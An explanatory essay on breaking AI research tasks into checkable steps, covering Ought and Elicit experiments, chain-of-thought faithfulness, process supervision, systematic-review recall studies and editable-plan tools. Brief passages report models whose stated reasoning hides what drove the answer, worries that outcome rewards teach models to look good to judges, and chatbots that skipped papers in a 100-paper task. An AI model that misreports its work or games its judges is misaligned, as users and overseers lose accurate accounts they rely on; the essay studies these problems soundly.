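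The last row shows the effect false alarms can have. When the check flags a correct step, the program may replace it with a wrong one. Correct steps are so much more common than wrong ones that the check does more harm than good once it spoils about 1.6 per cent of the correct steps.

The assumption that errors are independent can fail in two ways. If one badly scanned paper causes many of the errors, they fall in the same few runs, and more than 67 per cent of runs have no errors. It is more worrying if the check tends to fail where the steps fail. A model that has misread a sentence may well misread it again when a program prompts it to check its work. If the check therefore repairs only 20 per cent of the errors, it hardly helps. A person, a different model or an ordinary calculation is less likely to repeat the mistake.

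In the tutorial, Stuhlmüller and colleagues also ask how anyone could ever be confident in an answer if confidence shrinks with each step. They gave GPT-3 a correct four-step solution to an arithmetic problem about sharing cookies and had it estimate the chance that each step was right, assuming the earlier ones were. The estimates were 76, 57, 51 and 83 per cent, which multiply to 18 per cent. When GPT-3 judged the whole solution at once, its estimate was 32 per cent.

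Part of the solution is to use better checks. GPT-3 gave uncertain answers when checking multiplications that any calculator can confirm, and the tutorial's chapter on tools has the model pass them to a program. A step confirmed by a calculator barely lowers the probability that the whole chain is correct. But a calculator can't confirm that participants didn't know which group they were in, so long chains with many such judgements remain fragile.

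### Experiments with people and older models

Ought first tested the idea on people. Its researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and had each participant judge a single step, without the review or the other steps. Ought (2020) found that judgements of the claims alone separated true from false no better than chance. Judgements of arguments with one or two layers of steps did better across a range of settings, because false claims tended to rest on a step that looked implausible.

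Ought calls its analysis exploratory and acknowledges weaknesses in its methods. Owain Evans explained in a post about the results that the experiments involved no machine learning and were meant to test whether some proposals for aligning AI could work. The results suggest that people can catch some bad arguments with very little context, but checking short arguments about film reviews is very different from doing research.

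For *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues used text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. They started with the method Elicit used at the time, which picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answered from it. They ran this method on papers for which they knew the right answers, found the step that failed, improved it and repeated the process. The table shows accuracy on papers they had set aside for testing.

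| Task | Before | After | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| List the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| List the groups in each experiment | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| Say how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

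Many of these large gains came from better searching. The model could take in only a few thousand words at a time, so it could not read a whole paper. In the task about keeping to the treatment, the original method wrongly reported 51 times that the paper contained no information, each time after picking a paragraph without the answer. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so a program that finds the right paragraph for them adds less than it did in 2022.

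A much simpler program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was right 94 per cent of the time about whether a trial had used a placebo, but it described only 10 per cent of the placebos correctly.

Splitting also helped older models combine facts they already had. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models failed about 40 per cent of the questions for which they could answer every sub-question. Having the models ask and answer follow-up questions narrowed the gap.

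None of these experiments used a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a model already does some of the splitting itself, so an outside program probably improves its accuracy less. More recent evidence is only indirect. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that language models solve complex problems yet fail on simpler variants, which suggests that they reach right answers by mechanisms unlike human reasoning. If so, success on a hard question is poor evidence that the model would get the easy parts right, and the parts still need checking.

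In the podcast interview *Radically Better Reasoning* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2026), Elicit's co-founders Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun discuss building research tools around frontier models, which they describe as more powerful but less transparent than earlier ones. Stuhlmüller recalls a quick test in which his team asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team later asked how many papers they had analysed, Claude and ChatGPT replied that they had not done all 100. This is an anecdote from someone who sells a competing product, but even a more intelligent model can skip papers, while a program that goes through them one by one cannot unless it breaks down.

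### Displayed reasoning and the real cause of an answer

A chatbot can display its reasoning without any of this machinery, but the model may have reached its answer by some other route. Developers call the text in which a model works through a problem its chain of thought. Readers naturally take this text for the reason behind the answer, so it seems to offer steps they can check. The reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

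*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier findings that cast doubt on whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In one, models gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and justified them without mentioning the bias. In the other, researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the model often gave the same answer.

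Reppert and colleagues explain why it helps to produce the reasoning and the answer in separate model calls. When one call produces both, nobody can verify that the answer depended on the reasoning. If a second call has to answer from the reasoning, without other information that would let it solve the problem directly, its answer must depend at least partly on that reasoning.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, measured how much difference this makes. They tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, which is now several generations old, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether The Shins formed as a band before Paramore did. The model answered in three ways: by writing an ordinary chain of thought, by writing and answering sub-questions within a single call, and by answering each sub-question in a separate call.

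| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one call | Sub-questions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering sub-questions in separate calls made the model's final answers depend more on the steps, but the answers were less accurate than with a chain of thought. With some worked examples and no written reasoning, the model got 79.7 per cent right. A chain of thought added about 6 points to that, while sub-questions in separate calls added only 2.

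In the row on planted mistakes, Radhakrishnan and colleagues count a changed answer as a good sign, because it shows that the model was using its reasoning. But a model that uses its reasoning is also more likely to get the answer wrong when a step contains a real mistake. A user benefits from faithful steps only if someone checks them, and nobody checked them in this experiment.

When the user suggested a wrong answer, answering sub-questions within a single call gave the worst results, so dividing the text into questions was not enough. Answering them in separate calls gave the best results, presumably because those calls did not include the suggestion. This did not eliminate the suggestion's effect. The final call still included the original question and the suggestion, so the model could ignore any findings that did not fit. For the same reason, even separate calls do not guarantee that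 the steps caused the answer.

These tests are indirect, since nobody knows the model's real reasoning, and they cover one model and four sets of questions. The method also produced some sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, and some sets of findings that supported more than one answer.

Users of newer products may not see the model's reasoning. Stuhlmüller says in the Cognitive Revolution interview that OpenAI generally no longer gives Elicit the text of its models' reasoning. He puts more weight on the record of what a model did, such as which parts of a paper it opened. If a model comments on a new study's methods without opening the methods section, the comment isn't based on that section, however sensible the displayed reasoning looks.

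### Judging the process or the outcome

Developers can also use visible steps to decide what to reward. They can judge a system by its final answer alone, which is called outcome supervision, or by the steps that led to it, which is called process supervision. The final answer is usually enough for arithmetic, but nobody can wait to see whether a forecast about the next twenty years comes true, so a judge has to look at the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind it.

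Reppert and colleagues also worry that rewarding outcomes teaches a model to look good to whoever is judging. A report that claims to cover 100 papers may earn a high mark from a judge who does not count them. Stuhlmüller explains the failed toxicity test in the same way, speculating that AI companies reward the look of expert reasoning in a final report and do little to assess how the model produced it.

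Process supervision takes more work because somebody has to judge many steps instead of one answer. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Uesato and others on mathematical word problems, in which feedback on the process made the reasoning steps more correct and easier to interpret but required more human labels. Reppert and colleagues predicted that without better tools, training on outcomes would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance. By 2026, Stuhlmüller described the leading models as trained on outcomes and said that companies such as his own were trying to add reliable processes on top.

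Checking steps is a different job for developers than for users. In *Iterated Decomposition*, developers inspected the steps to improve a program, and they always had the right answer for comparison. A user with a new question doesn't have that answer and can judge only whether the steps are sensible and fit together, so the paper's accuracy gains do not show how well users would catch errors. Reppert and colleagues mention one encouraging experiment, in which people who could ask a model sub-questions got better at telling when it was right.

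### Checking without replaying every step

Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) to make the steps visible. It records every call a program makes to a model, including the exact instruction, the reply and any intermediate values. A developer sees the calls as a tree that expands from the main question down to the smallest sub-question. They can also list all calls of one type side by side and open any of them to see its input and output. Using ICE, Reppert and colleagues found that half of their placebo program was useless.

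Byun says in the interview that checking a result by going through the steps in order turned out to be inefficient and does not scale. The depth-3 procedure above makes 106 calls. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 53 minutes, which may be longer than reading the paper, so few users would bother.

She recommends checks that take the same effort however many steps there are. A sensitivity check changes an input to see whether the conclusion changes as it should. In the azithromycin example, a user could remove the paragraph about identical bottles and run the program again. If the program reported the same certainty that the bottles matched, that certainty must have come from something other than the paragraph.

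A consistency check looks for claims that cannot all be true, or splits the question differently to see whether the answer stays the same. Stuhlmüller finds that current models often fail these checks. A model may estimate a 30 per cent chance that a clinical trial will fail, then raise the estimate when someone mentions the average failure rate, which an expert would already have taken into account.

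Like repeating a question to a chatbot, a consistency check can miss an error that the model makes every time.

Stuhlmüller wants answers to come with what he calls a certificate, evidence in the output itself that the right reasoning took place. A certificate might list the sources the model consulted and show how the conclusion would change with different inputs. Mathematics already has something similar in formal proofs, which a reader or a computer can check without knowing how anyone found them. He thinks certificates for less exact subjects are underdeveloped, partly because they would be too much work for people to write.

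His example of a hard case is whether any paper refutes a given claim. If the model finds one, the user can read it. If the model reports that there is none, the only evidence is its search, so the user needs to know that the search would have found a refutation if one existed.

The quality of the search makes a large difference. Say that a refuting paper is as likely to exist as not. If the search finds such papers 90 per cent of the time, then after an empty search the chance that one exists is

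(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

If the search finds refuting papers only half of the time, the chance is still 33 per cent. Both searches display the same result, "no paper refutes this claim". To tell them apart, a user needs to see which databases and search terms the model used and which papers it rejected. It also helps to check whether the search finds papers that the user already knows to be relevant.

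### Judgements that do not split, and models that outgrow the structure

Some questions may not break into useful parts. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, compares them to biology, where he cannot predict what an organism will do next from knowing which genes are active in a cell. Choosing which drug to back could be similar, and something important could be lost when small findings are combined into a final judgement.

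Stuhlmüller partly agrees. He still finds models surprisingly useless for planning his company's strategy, and he thinks it would be very difficult to break a strategy into parts that anyone could formally verify. But he argues that partial checks are still worth having, because a program can detect that a plan contradicts an earlier claim even if it cannot determine whether the plan is good. He considers these checks safer for assessing a finished model than for training one, because a model in training would learn to exploit whatever they missed.

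The split can also be wrong. A program that asks only about bottles and labels may answer every sub-question correctly and still miss a side effect that let participants work out which drug they were on. The error arithmetic does not cover this case, because no step failed. Users can see and correct the sub-questions, and comparing two different splits may reveal a gap. But a missing question is harder to notice than a bad answer, and noticing it takes subject knowledge that many users lack.

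The most serious objection to this approach is what the AI researcher Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson". He argued that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems built around people's own knowledge of a problem. A hand-written list of steps for assessing placebos is the sort of structure he expected to lose. Elicit's history partly fits his argument. The company once led every literature review through a fixed sequence of steps, but from early 2025 it rebuilt its product around agents, which are models that choose their own next steps.

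Elicit kept the structure, though. Its agent now writes a program for each task, and the program runs as written. The design improves as models improve because the model chooses the steps, and the user can still inspect the process. This seems a good answer to the objection as far as accuracy goes, because the design no longer relies on a person knowing the best way to split a question.

Stuhlmüller also argues that writing steps in words makes a model's reasoning more reliable. Some researchers have tried to build models that reason entirely in streams of numbers, without turning intermediate results into text. He compares words to the digital signals in a computer. A slightly distorted word is still recognisable, so the next step can start from the correct one, whereas small errors in a continuous signal build up. On this view, stronger models may keep working in readable steps. He would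 have expected the alternative to be more successful by now, and he does not rule out that it will be.

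## Research workflows that treat every document the same way

A stack of research papers is easier to split up than a hard question because the same few sub-questions apply to every paper. Medical researchers work this way in a systematic review, which tries to gather every study on a question and summarise the results using rules set in advance. Two people usually extract the same details from each paper independently, then resolve any disagreements. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 67 weeks for a whole review.

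Elicit turns this routine into a workflow, a defined sequence of operations that a program applies the same way to every item.

### From a question to a cited report

The user starts by typing a question, such as whether creatine improves memory in healthy adults. The wording is easy to see and change, but a mistake in it affects every later stage.

The next stage is the search. In early 2025, Elicit searched Semantic Scholar, a free database, and kept the 500 papers that best matched the question (Lau and Golder, 2025, *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*). Users could see the list of papers but not the query, so another team could not repeat the search exactly. Elicit has since added keyword searches of several databases, which anyone can repeat, and now collects up to 40,000 papers. The most serious error at this stage is missing a paper,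 and nothing on the screen shows when this has happened.

Elicit then proposes screening criteria, such as "randomised trial" or "adults only", which the user can rewrite. A model checks every paper against every criterion. A table shows the verdicts and reasons, along with each paper's score, which determines whether it stays. The user can overrule any decision. In Lau and Golder's tests, the model let through nine studies from before 2015 although a criterion required later ones. One paper appeared twice in the results, with scores of 4.1 and 4.8, so Elicit rejected one copy and kept the other.

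For the remaining papers, Elicit builds a table with one row per paper and one column per question, such as what dose was given or how many people took part. The user chooses the questions and can click on a cell to see the passages its answer is based on. The model may invent a value, put the wrong label on a real one, or leave out part of the answer.

Finally, a model writes a report with citations, based on up to 200 papers. It may count the same evidence twice, because each row stands for a paper and researchers often publish several papers about one study. A review of breast reconstruction that Lau and Golder used had 41 publications from 35 studies. According to Elicit's help page, its newer research agent catches such overlaps. The report may also overstate what the papers show. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Stuhlmüller recalls a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data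 more accurately than Gemini 3 Pro, but the evidence directly supported a larger share of Gemini's claims.

### A table that the user keeps editing

Elicit's *Living Documents as a UX Pattern in AI*, an essay from May 2024, describes the table as a "living document" that people edit for weeks or months. Suppose someone reviewing 50 trials decides to look at doses as well. A chat thread would add another message, whereas the table gains a column with 50 new cells. If they wanted the daily dose but got the total, they can reword the column's question and run it again.

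Cells fill in as answers arrive, so a user can notice a badly worded question before all the cells are filled. Elicit also flags answers in which the model has low confidence.

The table can still be too big to check. Fifty papers and 20 questions make 1,000 cells, and checking them all at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. According to the same essay, people who upload around 3,000 papers typically scan the first 10 to 20 rows until the questions work, then download everything without viewing most of the results.

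Checking a random sample of cells would be safer than checking the first rows, which may be the papers that best match the question. If 60 randomly chosen cells are all right, the table's error rate is probably below 5 per cent, because at 5 per cent a sample of that size would contain no errors less than one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Because every paper gets the same question, a mistake in the sample may recur elsewhere, and one change to the column may fix many cells.

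### How many studies Elicit finds

In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder compared Elicit with four published reviews. They gave it each review's question, adjusted the screening criteria to match, and measured its recall, or sensitivity, which is the share of eligible studies it found and kept. They also asked the original reviewers whether any of the extra studies Elicit found should have been included, and the reviewers said 11 should have been.

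| Review | Known eligible studies | Elicit | Original review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 16 (28%) | 56 (97%) |
| Cost-effectiveness of exercise schemes | 51 | 13 (25%) | 50 (98%) |
| Drugs used in fertility treatment | 52 | 36 (69%) | 48 (92%) |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 16 (36%) | 41 (91%) |

Elicit's average recall was 39.5 per cent, against 94.5 per cent for the original reviews. The comparison favours the original reviews, because the list of eligible studies includes only studies that at least one of the two methods found. But this can't explain a gap of 55 points.

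The original reviews contained 195 studies. Elicit's search missed 91 of them, and its screening then rejected 34 of the remaining 104. Most of the missed studies were in Semantic Scholar, so the main problem was how Elicit chose its 500 papers, not which papers it had access to.

That same month, Elicit reported that it correctly screened in 94 per cent of papers, judged against published reviews. In Lau and Golder's tests, screening kept only 70 of those 104 studies, or 67 per cent. Its overall accuracy was much higher. If the four searches returned 2,000 papers in all, screening wrongly rejected 34 and wrongly kept 110, so it was right about 93 per cent of the time. Most of those papers were ineligible, and a tool can score well by rejecting them, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a review will be complete.

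Lau and Golder also praise Elicit's precision, the share of its results that are eligible. They report 41.8 per cent, against 7.55 per cent for the original searches, but they measured Elicit's precision after screening and the originals' before it. Before screening, about 115 of Elicit's 2,000 papers (6 per cent) were eligible, so its search was no more precise than the original ones.

Elicit's newer figures are much better. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, an abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues for a November 2026 conference, compared Elicit's workflow with reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. Search recall averaged 95.0 per cent across 888 reviews. In smaller samples, the workflow kept 96.9 per cent of eligible papers when it screened abstracts and 99.5 per cent when it screened full texts. All the researchers work for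 Elicit or the drug company Pfizer.

Elicit has changed a lot since Lau and Golder tested it, which may explain much of the difference. But Tang and colleagues also counted only studies with a digital object identifier, a permanent code that some reports and older papers lack. They used each review's title as the search query and do not state how many results a search could return, although returning more results raises recall. They tested each stage separately, whereas Lau and Golder followed studies through both search and screening. An independent team would need to repeat the full test on the current version to find out how much Elicit has improved.

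Automated searches often have low recall. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* reports a median recall of 36 per cent for software that looks for studies through citations. Lau and Golder mention an earlier test, from April 2023, in which Elicit found only 3 of the 17 studies in a published review.

### What a missed study costs

In a review with 50 eligible studies, a user with 39.5 per cent recall would get about 20 and miss about 30. Multiplying Tang and colleagues' three figures for search and screening (0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995) gives about 92 per cent, or about 46 studies. The original reviews' average of 94.5 per cent would mean about 47.

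Suppose that only two of the 50 studies report a rare but serious side effect. If the misses are random, the chance of missing both is

| Studies found | Chance of missing both |
|---|---|
| 20 of 50 | (30/50) × (29/49) ≈ 36% |
| 46 of 50 | (4/50) × (3/49) ≈ 0.5% |
| 47 of 50 | (3/50) × (2/49) ≈ 0.2% |

An average over the studies is less affected if the misses are random. With 20 studies of similar size instead of 50, the margin of error is about 58 per cent wider, but the average is not biased. However, misses are often not random. Suppose the 20 studies Elicit finds report an average improvement of 10 points, while the other 30, from less prominent journals, report 4. The average across all 50 is 6.4, but the review will report 10, even though all its citations are correct.

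A user who wants a quick overview or a few good papers to start from may not mind missing 30 studies. Lau and Golder recommend Elicit for early scoping and as a supplement to ordinary searches, but advise against relying on it alone for a systematic review, which usually aims to find at least 90 per cent of the relevant studies. Elicit found 11 studies that the original reviewers had overlooked, which supports using it as a supplement.

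### Errors in the cells

Elicit has done better in independent tests of extraction. In July 2024, Helms Andersen and colleagues ran Elicit and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on 30 articles and compared the results with data that two people had extracted separately and reconciled. Of 90 answers from each tool, 80 of Elicit's and 76 of ChatGPT's were complete, a difference that could easily be chance. Both tools did well on standard details such as the study design, but on the main outcome, which differed between reviews, Elicit gave complete answers for 22 of the 30 articles and ChatGPT for 21. Four of Elicit's answers and three of ChatGPT's contained false data, such as values that appeared nowhere in the article.

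To test ChatGPT, the researchers in effect carried out Elicit's workflow by hand, opening a new conversation for each article and sending the same three instructions every time. The result suggests that Elicit's advantage was repeating the procedure without 90 separate messages, and that it was not much better at reading a single paper.

At least one of the two tools made an error on 20 of the 90 items, but they made the same error only once, so anyone comparing their answers would probably have noticed nearly all of them. Helms Andersen and colleagues suggest letting an AI tool replace one of the two human extractors, while the other concentrates on the disagreements.

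Omissions may be a bigger problem than invented data. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's extractions from 20 trials, made in August and September 2024, with human reviewers' summaries on a nursing website. Of 140 cells, 6 were wrong, but 64 lacked important information that the summaries contained. Elicit gave an incomplete account of the treatment's effects in 19 of the 20 trials. In another 41 cells it gave more correct detail than the reviewers had. A link to the source helps a user confirm what is in a cell, but they have to read the rest of the paper to find what is missing.

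Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) compares Elicit and human reviewers against an agreed set of answers for 602 data points from 43 studies. Elicit was right 81.4 per cent of the time and the human reviewers 86.7 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tang and colleagues report 95.6 per cent accuracy for Elicit on 319 extraction tasks, but with newer models and different questions.

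Some teams still check everything. For *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a review about people who inject drugs, one of three reviewers checked each item that Elicit extracted. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) notes that the output of AutoLit, another review platform, still needs substantial human oversight.

### One program for 10,000 papers

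Since the redesign that began in early 2025, Elicit's agent has planned each task by writing a short program. Anthropic's *Making agentic workflows trustworthy and verifiable with a custom DSL* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, outlines the design. One component writes a plan in a purpose-built programming language, a second interprets the plan, and models carry out the individual tasks. AI Learning, a set of online course notes, identifies the speaker as Elicit's James Brady and the language as AshPL.

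An invented example, which is not real AshPL, might look like this:

```
papers = search("creatine and memory in healthy adults")
kept   = for each paper in papers: screen(paper, criteria)
table  = for each paper in kept:   extract(paper, questions)
report = summarise(table)
```

The agent writes these four lines, then ordinary software runs them and calls a model once for each paper at the second and third lines. No model decides whether it has read enough. The language is deliberately "Turing-incomplete", meaning it can't express every possible computation. Designers often restrict a language this way to rule out programs that never finish, which also makes the remaining programs easier to analyse.

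Byun says in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the aim was to apply the same process to item 9,999 as to item 5. This is meant to prevent a failure the company saw when it informally tested Claude and ChatGPT on about 100 toxicology papers. Neither analysed all of them, according to their own replies. Byun adds that no other model can guarantee this consistency. Her claim seems too strong, since any programmer can write a loop that runs the same process on every document, and Stuhlmüller mentions in the same interview that Anthropic had recently launched a workflow feature with similar properties.

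Putting every document through the same procedure doesn't guarantee consistent answers. The paper that scored both 4.1 and 4.8 went through the same screening twice. In a mixed collection, the same question may also not suit every document. A column asking what the placebo was suits a drug trial but not a case report on one patient, and the model may produce an answer anyway. This may partly explain why Elicit had its lowest recall on the two public health reviews, whose criteria Lau and Golder consider more ambiguous than those of the fertility review.

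### World models

Someone with a table of thousands of rows still has to work out what to do. Stuhlmüller ran several Elicit reviews for a friend with cancer and had about 5,000 papers left after filtering for the most relevant. He doubts that a language model could reason coherently about all of them at once. Elicit is therefore working on what he calls world models, which are explicit descriptions of how the parts of a problem affect each other. A language model would update these descriptions as it read each paper, and people could inspect them.

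He wants such a description to support predictions (how will this patient do?), interventions (what if immune therapy follows the chemotherapy?) and counterfactuals (what would have happened with a different drug last year?). One suitable form is a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In a made-up example, a drug works only if it binds to its target, the cell then releases a certain substance, and the substance shrinks the tumour. The first step has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the second and third have chances of 50 and 40 per cent if the step before them happens, so the drug has a 16 per cent chance of working. If a new paper lowers the second probability to 25 per cent, the overall chance falls to 8 per cent. The user can see which arrow changed and which paper led to the change.

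This could also stabilize current models' estimates, which Stuhlmüller finds too easy to shift. If a fact is already in the graph, mentioning it again should not change the estimate.

He doesn't think every problem suits arrows. For Elicit's own planning, he would use a spreadsheet of users and revenue alongside a map of which product features depend on which. The difficulty is keeping the two consistent, so that a model doesn't give different forecasts from the spreadsheet and the map. He describes all this as ongoing research.

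Even a consistent graph can be wrong. If doctors tend to give a drug to their healthier patients, anyone relying on a graph without an arrow from health to treatment will credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. A missing arrow, like a missing sub-question, is hard for a non-expert to notice. With an inspectable graph, an expert can at least point to the mistake, which they couldn't do with only an estimate of 16 per cent.

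### Finished reports from deep research agents

Many people who want a summary of the evidence use a general "deep research" agent, such as those from the large AI companies. The agent takes a question, searches and reads, and returns a report with citations. This takes far less effort than setting up criteria and columns, and it suits questions whose answers are not in research papers. Users have different things to check with each design.

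| What the user wants to check | Typical deep research report | Elicit's review workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Is this claim supported? | Follow the citation | Click the cell to see the passage |
| Which papers did it consider? | Those it cites, and sometimes a log of pages opened | Every paper the search returned |
| Why did it leave a paper out? | Usually no record | A reason and a quotation |
| Did every paper get the same questions? | Hard to tell | Yes, one per column |
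| What if one criterion changes? | Ask again and compare two reports | Edit the criterion and rerun the later steps |

Citations let a reader check each claim in a report, but they don't show which documents the agent never opened, and the worked example with 50 studies shows how much that can matter. The record of excluded papers is useful only if someone reads it, and Elicit's account of people who download thousands of rows without viewing them suggests that many users won't.

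Elicit now also offers an agent that returns finished reports. The company says users can follow the agent's methods in real time and inspect citations for every sentence. In its changelog, Elicit reports that the agent covered 76.7 per cent of the key considerations in a set of drug-development decisions, against 68.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Elicit created this benchmark and says in the same announcement that models are "trained on" it, so the result is weak evidence that the agent reasons better in general.

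### When the tools move inside the agent

On 30 September 2026, Elicit announced that its separate tools for finding papers and extracting data were becoming skills within its agent. People can still open old sessions, but they continue the work in a new session with the agent. When Elicit launched its first research agents in December 2025, it argued that real research involves going back and changing direction, and that a "rigid, linear process" gets in the way.

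This appears to abandon only fixed sequences of interface screens. Searching, screening and extracting remain separate operations, and the agent decides how to combine them. The full systematic review also remains valuable where outsiders prescribe the steps. In May 2026, Elicit adapted it to PRISMA 2020, a reporting guideline that requires reviewers to document every search and account for the papers they exclude. Byun points out that companies all have to do such reviews in much the same way, so a fixed path hardly restricts them.

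Elicit also introduced "Routines", in which the agent repeats a task on a schedule, such as updating a comparison of competing drugs every week. Reviews go out of date, and Elicit cites a count of 8,477 systematic reviews from 2003 to 2024, of which 64 per cent were never updated. The user reads the proposed instructions and schedule before activating a Routine, and the agent then emails any updates. If the user misses a mistake at that point, the agent will repeat it in every run.

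Independent testing also becomes harder when an agent writes a new program for each request. Lau and Golder could test one fixed workflow on four reviews and expect the results to apply to other people who used it at the time. With an agent, two people with the same question may get different searches, and a good result for one program doesn't guarantee a good result for the next.

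## Editable plans, documents and canvases

When an agent writes a new plan for every request, the user has a reason to read and correct it. Several designs let users do this by keeping the work in a lasting object, such as a plan, document or diagram, that both the user and the model can edit.

People who analyse data through chat often need to make such corrections. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues watched 15 people from their own research institute use ChatGPT with a plugin that wrote and ran code. The tasks included cleaning up a table of food choices and finding the countries whose happiness scores had changed most. Of the participants' 301 messages, 106 steered the model's work, and 36 corrected an assumption it had made. Another 57 helped people check the results.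 For example, one person asked why the USA was missing from a set of maps.

A typical conversation had about 20 replies, which averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of explanation, so a user who wanted to check everything had nearly 500 lines of code to read. People lost track of assumptions as they piled up across replies. Some participants asked for an undo button. Without one, they typed requests such as "undo the last step" and hoped the model would comply.

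### One task in three versions

Kazemitabaar and colleagues then built two tools, Phasewise and Stepwise, and a chat tool for comparison, all using GPT-4 Turbo. One test task was to find the 20 most popular dramas with only one genre in a table of Korean dramas, judged by ratings and votes. The table contained two traps. Some dramas had the genre "Unknown", which a program will count as one genre, and some had extreme vote counts that would distort the ranking.

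In the chat version, the model lists its assumptions as bullet points that the user can't edit, writes one program for the whole job, runs it immediately and prints 20 titles. The list doesn't show when a title's genre is unknown. The user can read the code or open the program's intermediate tables, but can only fix a mistake by sending a message, and the model then writes another program.

Phasewise divides the whole job into three stages. It first shows the columns the model has selected as relevant, with editable assumptions under each. The user can open a summary of the genre column, see "Unknown" among the values and add an assumption that such dramas do not count. One participant caught the error this way. The second stage is a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit, with optional steps to tick. In the third stage, the model writes the code.

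Stepwise handles one small goal at a time. The first might be to keep only the dramas with no other genre. The user sees the assumptions for that step, edits them if necessary, runs a few lines of code and inspects the resulting table before the model proposes the next step. When a step involves the votes, the user can ask for a histogram in a side panel, notice the extreme values and exclude them before the ranking.

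Both new tools have this side panel, which keeps exploratory questions out of the main work. Participants used it for 82 queries about the data, and three-quarters of those were to understand what the data contained.

### More control, similar results

The experiment had 18 participants from a large research university, all of whom regularly analysed data in Python. Each did six tasks, two with each tool, so each tool had 36 attempts. The researchers made the tasks hard enough that the model failed all of them without help. Participants knew they were responsible for finding its mistakes. When they thought they had the right result, they told the experimenter, who gave them a hint and let them continue if an error remained.

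| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant thought the task was finished, but an error remained | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| No correct result within 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Participants felt more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise than with chat, and found it easier to step in when the model went wrong and to check its solution. But they did not feel more successful, and the tools did not differ reliably in what participants achieved or how fast they worked, although timings are rough when people have to think aloud.

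The first row of the table suggests that working in steps may help people notice errors, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. The second row shows the opposite pattern, with even smaller numbers. It also makes all three tools look better than they are, because it counts people who got the right result only after a hint, so the first row is the better measure of checking. In total, experienced analysts who had been told to expect mistakes said they were finished when the result was wrong in 31 of 108 attempts.

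The ratings are also hard to interpret because the chat tool lacked a side panel and editable code as well as editable steps. Many users found it frustrating that they could not edit the code, so some of the extra feeling of control may have come from being able to fix a line by hand. However, one participant said they looked critically at the editable assumptions but would "just go with" the fixed ones in the chat version.

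Five participants sometimes preferred to steer the model by typing chat messages. One knew exactly what a message would do but could not predict the effect of changing an assumption. Another worried about filling in the structured fields properly. In chat, they could write something vague and let the model work it out.

The study is from 2024, and a current model would probably avoid some of these traps without help. Later systems have applied the same idea to research, personal dilemmas and business decisions.

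### What happens to an edit

Being able to edit an assumption is useful only if the edit carries through to the result. In Phasewise and Stepwise, changing an early step makes the model regenerate everything after it, which erases any corrections the user has made to later steps. Several participants avoided editing early steps for this reason. One wanted the tool to highlight the later parts that an edit had made invalid and leave them in place.

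If the user edits a late step, such as the code, the assumptions above it don't change, so the plan on the screen no longer describes the program. Sometimes the model also ignored an edited assumption when it wrote the code. This is worse than a lost edit, because the screen shows the correction while the program still uses the old assumption, and anyone who checks only the plan will think the problem is solved.

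Both tools keep the earlier version in a separate tab when someone edits an early step. The user can go back to it, but has no way to combine the good parts of two versions.

*Cocoa* (2024) puts the plan into a document editor. Feng, Pu and colleagues had first learned from nine researchers that they already kept ideas, open questions and meeting notes in running documents. The researcher calls up an agent within the document, and the agent proposes a list of steps. The researcher can rewrite the steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. They can run the steps one at a time, edit what the agent produces and run a step again. In one example, the agent has completed three steps towards a summary of methods for collecting human feedback and asks the researcher for guidance on the next.

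Editing the output of a step is useful when the plan is sound but the agent has carried it out badly. If a search for papers returns two irrelevant ones, the researcher can delete them before the agent summarises the rest, without working out which instruction would have excluded them.

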